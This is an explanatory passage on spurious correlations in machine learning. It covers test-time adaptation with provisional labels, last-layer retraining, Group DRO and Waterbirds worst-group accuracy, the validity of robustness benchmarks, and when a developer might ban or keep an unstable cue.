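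4. Correct this classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
5. Combine its corrected predictions with those of the stable predictor.

The new classifier in step 3 can't use the stable features. If it could, it would reproduce the provisional labels perfectly by copying the stable predictor, and would learn nothing about the unstable features.

The method makes three assumptions about the stable features X₁, the unstable features X₂ and the label Y, which is 0 or 1. First, X₁ must be stable in the new domain as well as in training. Second, X₁ must be informative, meaning that it predicts Y at least slightly better than chance in the new domain. Third, X₁ and X₂ must be *complementary*, meaning that they are independent among examples with the same label. In the cow example, once we know that an animal is a cow, its outline would not help us predict the ground it stands on.

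The provisional label Ŷ is a random draw. If the stable predictor gives label 1 a probability of 75%, then Ŷ is 1 with a probability of 75%. Let ε₀ be the share of examples with true label 0 whose provisional label is also 0, and let ε₁ be the corresponding share for label 1. Among inputs with the same unstable features, a provisional label of 1 comes either from a true 1 that the predictor labelled correctly or from a true 0 that it labelled wrongly:

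P(Ŷ = 1 | X₂) = ε₁ · P(Y = 1 | X₂) + (1 − ε₀) · P(Y = 0 | X₂)

This step uses complementarity, without which the error rates could differ from one value of X₂ to another. Solving for the unknown probability gives the correction:

P(Y = 1 | X₂) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X₂) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

The denominator is above zero whenever X₁ is informative. The second formula combines the two predictions. It uses the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)):

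logit P(Y = 1 | X₁, X₂) = logit P(Y = 1 | X₁) + logit P(Y = 1 | X₂) − logit P(Y = 1)

Adding logits multiplies odds. Both predictions include the overall frequency of label 1, so that frequency would count twice without the last term.

### The correction on the coloured digits

In the test environment, a digit's shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time, and a red digit has label 1 only 10% of the time. Suppose the developer knows the first figure from training but not the second. The stable predictor gives label 1 a probability of 75% or 25%, depending on the shape. A random draw from these probabilities matches the true label with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, so ε₀ and ε₁ are both 62.5%. If the stable predictor's probabilities are accurate, the developer can calculate this number from them alone, without test labels.

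Red digits then receive the provisional label 1 with frequency 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.4. The developer can observe this 0.4 and insert it in the formula:

(0.4 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.1

This is the true value. If the shape of a red digit suggests label 1, the odds for that label are now 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so the predictor correctly follows the colour instead. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 90%.

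If the developer used 0.4 without the correction, the odds for label 1 would be 3 × 2/3 = 2. Predictions would follow the shape whenever it conflicted with colour, and accuracy would stay at 75%. The provisional labels would give the correct direction of colour's association with the label but greatly understate its strength.

Dividing by 0.25 also multiplies sampling error by four. With 1,000 red digits, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.03 if the developer averages the stable predictor's probabilities instead of drawing labels, compared with about 0.01 if the developer had 1,000 true labels. A weaker stable predictor makes the denominator smaller and the estimate noisier, but Eastwood and colleagues prove that even a barely informative one leads to the best possible classifier with enough unlabelled data.

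### Results with and without adaptation

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on the coloured digits, on artificial data with the same structure, and on two sets of real images, PACS and Camelyon17. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and each model is tested on the style left out of its training. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from five hospitals. The table gives accuracy in the new domain.

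| Test domain | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Boosting, before adaptation | Boosting, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 9.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Coloured digits | 27.9% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| PACS: photographs | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS: art | 79.3% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| PACS: cartoons | 74.3% | 75.4% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
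| PACS: sketches | 65.4% | 65.6% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% |

On the digits, adaptation reached 88.7% accuracy, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled data from the test domain. The contributions of the individual steps roughly matched the arithmetic. Adaptation without the correction reached 78.0%, and the correction raised this to 83.4%. Adjusting the stable predictor's probabilities to match its actual accuracy raised it to 84.9%, and repeating the whole procedure for five rounds, with the combined predictions as new provisional labels, raised it to 88.7%. In a domain where colour carried no information, the method scored 69.2%, slightly below the 69.9% of invariant risk minimisation, so trying to use an uninformative cue did little harm.

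These figures depend partly on test labels, because the researchers, like Arjovsky and colleagues before them, used labelled examples from the test domain to choose the training settings.

On PACS, adaptation gave smaller but consistent gains of 2.1 to 2.9 points. On Camelyon17, it gave little or no advantage. Invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training there either, which suggests that a well-trained network relied little on features that differed between these hospitals. Tuning had a much larger effect. Eastwood and colleagues raised the accuracy of ordinary training from about 70% to about 90% by lowering the learning rate and stopping training early.

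### When the features are not independent

Complementarity is the hardest assumption to check, because it concerns examples with the same label and the new domain has no labels. Eastwood and colleagues show with a small example that the method needs it. Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent coin tosses. In one world the label is 1 if both are heads, and in another it is 1 if X₁ is heads and X₂ is tails. The stable feature, X₁, has the same relation to the label in both worlds, but X₂ has opposite relations. The unlabelled data look identical, so no procedure can tell the worlds apart without labels. The correction formula gives label 1 a probability of 25% whatever X₂ is, so in this example the method would ignore X₂ and fall back on the stable predictor, which misses a gain but does no harm.

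Other violations are worse. Suppose that in a new set of digits the colour depends on the shape instead of the label, and matches the label that the shape suggests 80% of the time. A red digit then has label 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and colour adds nothing once the shape is known. The red digits receive the provisional label 1 with the same frequency, 0.65, and the correction turns this into

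(0.65 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 1.1

The algorithm caps this value at 1 and so treats red as always meaning label 1. It follows colour with complete confidence and is right 65% of the time, whereas shape alone would have been right 75% of the time. The method treats any dependence between shape and colour as evidence about the label, but here the dependence had another source. An impossible value like 1.1 is at least a warning, but a weaker dependence would not produce one.

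The method has worked well even when its assumption that the two inputs are independent given the label was violated. Eastwood and colleagues ran it on artificial data of this kind, and it scored 88.6%, against 69.6% for invariant risk minimisation. They suggest that the violation was weak in the test domain or that some milder condition is enough.

A simpler explanation may be that the network learned to undo a flip in the data. The program that made these data took a noisy copy of the label and flipped it whenever the stable input was 1. Undoing the flip recovers the noisy copy, which is independent of the stable input given the label. Ordinary training scored only 11.6% on the same data, about what one would expect if the network had undone the flip and kept relying on the copy after its correlation with the label reversed. If so, the learned features satisfied the assumption even though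 the raw inputs did not, and the result is weak evidence about real violations. PACS is better evidence because there is no reason to think that complementarity holds there.

### Changing label frequencies

The first assumption can fail even for a core feature such as the shape of a digit, if the label becomes more or less common in the new domain. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, extend the approach to such cases. They replace the fixed probability of the label given the core feature with the ratio

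P(core feature | Y = 1) / P(core feature | Y = 0)

For the digits, this ratio is 3 whenever the shape suggests label 1, no matter how common that label is. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of the label given the unstable features produces the combined prediction, because those odds already reflect how common the label is in the new domain.

Li and colleagues use the unstable features in a second way. They train a separate predictor for each training domain, use an image's background or style to estimate which domain it most resembles, and weight the predictors accordingly. This helps when the core feature is too weak to supply good provisional labels. However, a weighted average of these predictors can only represent relations that fall between those seen in training. In the two training environments of the coloured digits, a red digit has label 1 in 80% and 90% of cases. No average of these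 gives 10%, so a reversal can be detected only from the provisional labels.

Average accuracy on PACS was 83.4%, compared with 81.2% for Stable Feature Boosting and 78.0% for ordinary training. On Office-Home, another collection of objects in several styles, the three averages, in the same order, were 72.0%, 69.6% and 67.6%. The lead over GMDG, the strongest competing method, was 1.9 points on PACS but only 0.3 on Office-Home and 0.2 on the larger DomainNet. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory depends on separating core from unstable features, under conditions that are hard to verify in real data. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) applies the original steps of provisional labelling, correction and combination to graphs, which are data made of objects and the links between them.

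### Adaptation with a few labels

A few true labels from the new domain can replace much of this procedure. If colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, the chance that it agrees in at least half of 20 labelled digits is below one in 100,000, so 20 labels are enough to show that the colour rule has reversed. This requires no assumption of independence. It is harder to determine whether a network that relied on colour has learned enough about shape to use the new labels.

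A network that relies on an unstable feature has often learned the stable one too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which 95% of the birds had their usual background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. When every training bird had its usual background, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on such pictures, so the other two had learned nearly as much about birds, but the background outweighed this in their predictions.

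Their method therefore freezes every layer except the last, which turns the learned features into a decision, and retrains that layer on a small labelled set with equal numbers of examples from each combination of label and background. Retraining takes minutes even for large ImageNet models. The method works only if the network has already learned the core feature. When a simple digit predicted the label perfectly in training and the core feature was a photograph of a car or a truck, the method could not recover the core feature well.

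What the last layer learns depends on the data used to retrain it. If the groups in that data are equal in size, the background does not help predict the type of bird, so the layer learns to give it little weight. This is a form of removal that takes little compute. With labelled examples from the new domain, the layer can instead learn to use the background in whatever way works there. Kirichenko and colleagues cite independent work that got strong results by retraining the last layer on the target domain.

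Researchers had also reported gains from retraining on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set, which was puzzling. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining on such data brought no improvement over ordinary training, but that worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out data had more even group proportions. Their experiments did not support their initial suspicion that retraining helps because a network squeezes its training examples, but not fresh ones, into tight clusters dominated by the common groups.

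Some methods achieve this balance without group labels. One that Hill and colleagues examined weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label and γ is a setting. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Badly predicted examples tend to conflict with the shortcut, as in shortcut saturation, so the weights make the groups more even. They also give more weight to examples whose labels are wrong.

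Khani and Liang's result about balanced data also applies here. The last layer of a common image network has about 2,000 inputs, and the smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has 56 pictures. A balanced set with 56 pictures per group leaves many directions in the input space uncovered, so the retrained layer may still give the background some weight.

### Trading stability against predictiveness

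If a developer can collect neither labels nor a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new domain, the model has to use each cue in the same way everywhere. The developer can still choose how much the model relies on unstable cues. Eastwood and colleagues cite two methods for adjusting this, one of which is *anchor regression*. It splits a model's errors into a part that varies with the environment and a part that does not, and a setting controls how heavily it penalises the first part. When the two parts have equal weight, the method is ordinary regression. A heavier penalty on the first part gives more stable predictions that fit the training data less closely.

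In *quantile risk minimisation*, an earlier method by Eastwood and others, the developer chooses a probability α, and the method minimises the error that the model stays below in that share of environments. Suppose colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in nine out of ten future environments and 10% of the time in the tenth. At α = 0.8, the developer should choose the colour rule, since it is 85% accurate in 90% of environments. At α = 0.95, the tenth environment counts too, so the shape rule is better because it is 75% accurate everywhere. On the coloured digits, a version of this method set for stability scored 71.4%, about the same as other methods that avoid colour.

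Adaptation avoids this choice by learning a different rule for each environment. In the example, it could reach 85% accuracy in the nine ordinary environments and 90% in the tenth. But it needs a batch of inputs that all come from one environment. If half the inputs come from a source where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and half from one where it agrees 10% of the time, colour agrees with the label half the time overall. A model adapted to this mixture would ignore colour and get 75% accuracy from shape alone, although it could reach 90% on each source separately.

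Adaptation also does not suit a cue that people reject for reasons other than instability. If identity terms predict abuse on a new platform, a comment filter that adapts to that platform will learn to use them again and will keep deleting harmless comments about the groups they name.

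## What a relative definition changes in benchmarks and model choice

Developers deciding whether to remove a cue, keep it or adapt to it usually compare methods by their scores on a benchmark, a shared dataset with a scoring rule. The benchmark's creators have already decided which cues a good model should ignore, and that decision affects which method scores best.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

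Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset from two existing collections. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, waterbirds and landbirds each appear equally often on both backgrounds.

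Real waterbirds live near water, so a birdwatcher could reasonably want a classifier to use the background. Sagawa and colleagues treat the background as spurious because they already knew that image classifiers can rely on it instead of recognising the object. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) calls Waterbirds the most widely used dataset of its kind and notes that the dataset tests only one shortcut, the background.

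The usual score is worst-group accuracy. A group g is one combination of label and background, and

worst-group accuracy = min over g of P(f(x) = y | group g)

In the example below, the group shares are roughly those of the Waterbirds training set and the accuracies are invented.

| | Share of training pictures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 80% | 92% |
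| Waterbird on land | 1% | 60% | 90% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 95% | 91% |
| Average with training shares | | 97.0% | 93.2% |
| Average with balanced backgrounds | | 86.7% | 92.4% |
| Worst group | | 60% | 90% |

Model A is better on data like the training data, but Model B is better once more than about 23% of each kind of bird appear in unusual surroundings. Model B has the higher worst-group accuracy whatever that percentage is, because worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on how common the groups are.

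A model's average accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is at least as high as its accuracy on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the accuracy the model would have in deployment on the least favourable mixture, such as one containing only waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues say they want good performance on every such mixture, so the measure uses a relative definition of spuriousness with a very broad set of deployment distributions. Sagawa and colleagues avoided a still broader set, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, because it can lead to models built to handle implausible cases.

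### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues also studied a training method that targets the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with

minimise over θ: max over g of E[ℓ | group g]

where θ stands for the network's weights. The algorithm keeps a separate weight for each group. At each step it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the group weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that example, with a larger adjustment if the group's weight is larger. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence. The developer has to know the group of every training example, but the network never receives it as an input.

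A large network can fit every training picture perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest group loss leaves nothing to improve. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, Group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% in the worst group under standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues got large gains only when they prevented a perfect fit to the training data, either by strongly penalising large weights or by ending training early. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a setting, because small groups suffer more from overfitting. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the landbirds on land.

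After tuning both methods, they obtained these test accuracies:

| Dataset and cue | Average: ordinary | Average: Group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (gender) | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MNLI (negation words) | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A simpler method, sampling all groups equally often, came close to group DRO on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, but reached only 64.8% on MNLI, below ordinary training.

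The groups don't have to be exactly right to help. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender attribute with lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

Choosing the settings is harder than these results suggest. Researchers choose them using the Waterbirds validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would normally have only a skewed one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that when the rare groups were tiny, validation scores consistently overestimated test performance and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. The study warns that a long search may select a model that got two minority examples right by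 luck. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right, so the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts does is 94%.

Newer methods try to work without group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed disturbance to the training inputs of a trained network. Predictions flip far more often on examples that conflict with the shortcut, because the network has fitted those individually instead of with a shared rule. Using the examples found this way to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The training needs no group labels, but worst-group accuracy is still measured on the four groups that Sagawa and colleagues defined.

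### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods and found that benchmarks for spurious correlations often rank them differently, although they should rank them similarly if they all measured the same thing. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer, was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about as much between methods on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, so the disagreement is not due to one benchmark having become too easy.

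Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem. To test this last requirement, they needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compute

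K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted network) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary network) ]

K is high when discouraging the shortcut greatly improves performance on the worst group. It depends both on how strongly the cue and label are correlated and on how easily the network can learn each of them, so it is relative to the learner. For example, a network that receives only greyscale images cannot use the colour of the digits, however strong the correlation.

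The table gives K for six benchmarks. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how strongly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Validity against similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
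| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals or plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNet-9, used here with its original pictures, fails all three requirements. MNLI meets the first two but not the third. Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticizing the use of MNLI for a purpose its makers did not intend. The choice of cue may also matter, since negation is a necessary cue rather than an irrelevant one. Bell and colleagues also built a task with animals and plants from two continents so that the continent would be of no practical use as a cue. By their account, this task still meets the first two requirements, so differences between groups don't by themselves show that a benchmark tests a spurious correlation.

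NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which suggests that its difficulty comes mainly from something other than a background cue. If so, a method can be excellent at suppressing a background cue and still perform poorly on NICO++.

Bell and colleagues recommend that a developer with a new dataset calculate K, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. In their test, this gave the best or equal-best result on five of eight datasets, compared with choosing the method with the highest average score. The gains were mostly small, and on one dataset the result was 3.6 points worse than when the method was chosen by its average over all benchmarks. Reweighting, resampling and Group DRO did consistently well across benchmarks, so they are reasonable defaults. Calculating K requires group labels, and its values are not comparable between different types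 of network.

Bell and colleagues also tested Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, on which image models do worse for non-Western regions. Its K was low. They therefore question whether methods against spurious correlations are the right way to reduce this gap, though it is clearly harmful. They add that benchmarks may contain "notions of spuriousness whose appropriateness is context-sensitive".

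### When accuracy rises on both sides of a shift

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods across seven datasets with distribution shifts. Other researchers found that models with higher accuracy before a shift usually have higher accuracy after it, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Some took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

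The coloured digits show why that conclusion may not follow. Let w be the share of images with conflicting cues on which a model follows colour, and let p again be the rate at which colour agrees with the label. If w does not depend on which cue is right, the model's accuracy is

0.75 + w(p − 0.75)

| Model | Training, p = 0.85 | Mild shift, p = 0.80 | Reversal, p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows shape (w = 0) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
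| Follows each half the time (w = 0.5) | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Follows colour (w = 1) | 85% | 80% | 10% |

After the mild shift, the models that rely most on colour still do best, so a plot of accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it rises. After the reversal, the order is the opposite. A shift penalises reliance on colour only if it lowers p below 0.75. This agrees with a more general condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that the non-causal correlation has to reverse or become much noisier.

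In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed accuracy on the line, so they consider these datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They suggest finding better datasets by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

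Someone who holds a relative view could interpret the same results differently. If the popular datasets resemble the shifts that occur in deployment, a rising line is good news, because the cues the models rely on are harmless there. The disagreement is then about whether a benchmark should sample typical deployments or test for one kind of failure. Both can be useful, but a good score on the first does not guarantee a good score on the second.

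The shape of the line is not conclusive evidence of whether a cue does damage. Real models also differ in how well they recognise shapes, and better shape recognition raises accuracy on both sides of a shift, which can hide the damage from a cue. Noisy labels can have the opposite effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, in an experiment on satellite images, the rising line broke down when models fitted noisy labels exactly but persisted when training stopped earlier or the labels were clean.

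### Subsets where better models do worse

Even when models that are more accurate before a shift also tend to be more accurate on the whole shifted test set, they can be less accurate on parts of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts by training up to 4,200 models per dataset and recording which shifted examples each one classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to pick a subset of a given size for which accuracy before the shift correlated as negatively as possible with accuracy on the subset, and checked the result on models not used in the selection.

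The largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3 ranged from 6% of the test data for PACS to about 75% for chest X-rays. The correlation across models was 0.86 on all the X-rays from the new hospital system, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

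Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models misclassified most often gave a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not just collections of hard cases. The evidence that spurious cues are responsible is weaker. The optimiser chose the examples because they showed the pattern. Testing them on new models does not show that new examples would behave the same way, and attempts to describe the subsets in words gave inconsistent results. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.3 shows only a tendency in that direction.

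### What a study needs to report

Under a relative definition, the claim that a feature is spurious is incomplete until researchers specify the deployment distributions. These could be all mixtures of four given groups, or the data from one hospital's scanner over the next year. This choice also determines which test sets are relevant. One shifted test set is seldom enough, since a model may do well on it and badly on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models on several shifted test sets, after adjusting for their accuracy on familiar data. For the same two test sets, success on one was associated with success on the other for some models and with failure for others. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues also challenge the assumption that such tests capture the failures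 of question-answering models in use.

Results at a single strength of correlation can mislead too. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), specialised methods significantly beat ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then they did poorly compared with a model trained without the added correlation. Whether these methods seem worth using therefore depends on the strengths tested, and plotting results across many strengths shows where the recommendation changes. Similarly, ImageNet-OOC1k grades the mismatch between objects and backgrounds instead of dividing images into matched and mismatched, and Yang and colleagues varied the share of misleading pictures in their training data.

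In the formula for the digits, w measures reliance on colour, and the harm compared with the shape rule is w(0.75 − p). The same reliance can therefore lower accuracy by 65 points in one deployment and raise it by 15 in another. Researchers can estimate w by editing an image's colour and observing the prediction, but finding p requires knowledge of the deployment, so a study that measures only reliance has not shown harm.

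The size of an improvement also depends on the comparison model. In Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, Group DRO beats ordinary training in worst-group accuracy by 79 points when both stop after one pass through the data, by 63 points with a strong penalty on large weights, and by 28 points when the researchers tune each method separately. The last comparison is the fairest for a developer choosing between methods. The natural comparison for a claim about the cue itself is a model that never had access to it.

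### Choosing a rule for the coloured digits

Suppose a developer must choose between the colour rule and the shape rule before knowing where the model will run. With probability q, colour will agree with the label 90% of the time, and otherwise it will agree 10% of the time. The expected accuracy of the colour rule is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

The colour rule's average exceeds the shape rule's 75% only if q is greater than 0.8125. At q = 0.9 the colour rule averages 82%. At q = 0.8, where the correlation reverses in one deployment out of five, it averages 74%, which makes colour the worse choice.

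If the developer has many sites, q is the share of ordinary ones and 82% is the accuracy over all of them, assuming equal numbers of images. With only one site, the model's accuracy will be either 90% or 10%, depending on the type of site, rather than the 82% average.

Errors may also cost more in the reversed environment, for example because staff there have no second check. If each error there costs c times as much as elsewhere, the colour rule has the lower expected cost only when

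q > 0.65c / (0.15 + 0.65c)

| Relative cost of an error after reversal, c | Colour is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.956 |
| 10 | 0.977 |

A developer who cares only about the worst case should choose shape whenever a reversal is possible, because shape's 75% accuracy is better than colour's 10%. But this choice also depends on which environments are possible. If p can only be 0.8 or 0.9, as in training, colour's worst case is 80%, so the developer should choose colour.

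If accuracy must not fall below 65% in any environment, the model can follow colour in about 15% of conflicts. This raises accuracy by 2.3 points in the ordinary environment but lowers it by 10 points after a reversal. Whether the gain justifies the risk again depends on q and c. A developer who can adapt the model after deployment may not have to make this choice.

### The practical case for an absolute rule

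All these calculations need a value for q, and developers often have little evidence about it. Suppose a team surveys 20 sites and finds the usual relation between colour and label at 18 of them. The estimate is 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.8125. But if the true value were only 0.8125, the team would still find the relation at 18 or more sites about a quarter of the time. Most datasets include fewer than 20 sites, and a model may be used by people its developers never expected. A rule such as "never use the background" requires no estimate of q, and an auditor can test compliance by swapping backgrounds.

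The estimate of p is even less reliable when people try to manipulate the model. If the digits were forms that people submit for approval, anyone who learned that the model followed colour could choose the colour that gave the answer they wanted. The value of p would then depend on what attackers did, and past data would be a poor guide to it. Changing a digit's shape is harder, because a 3 that looks like an 8 is of little use as a 3. Core features are often harder to fake, which is a practical reason to prefer them even while the shortcut still works.

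Developers can also use a relative standard to excuse failures. When a model fails at a new hospital, its developer can reply that the hospital was never part of the intended deployment. A developer can also defend a model's use of a correlation by saying that it holds in aggregate. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues discuss the view that such a correlation is not spurious, and object that stable correlations, such as the one between gender and occupation, can still do harm.

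Defenders of the relative view reply that uncertainty about the deployment and the presence of attackers are themselves facts about the deployment, so a developer can include them in the list of distributions or choose a worst-case criterion. Requiring developers to publish that list before testing leaves them few excuses, and reporting results for each group reveals failures that an average would hide. An absolute rule also leaves room for judgement, because someone still has to decide which features are core. It can also reduce accuracy. If q is really 0.99, a ban on colour lowers average accuracy from 89.2% to 75%, and a drop of that size in a medical system would mean about 14 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

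These answers are strongest where one organisation controls the inputs, learns the true labels soon afterwards and can withdraw the model quickly. For example, if a laboratory sorts slides from its own scanner, banning a cue it can monitor would reduce accuracy for little benefit. The absolute rule works better for spam and fraud filters, where opponents adapt, and for products sold to buyers the seller cannot monitor.
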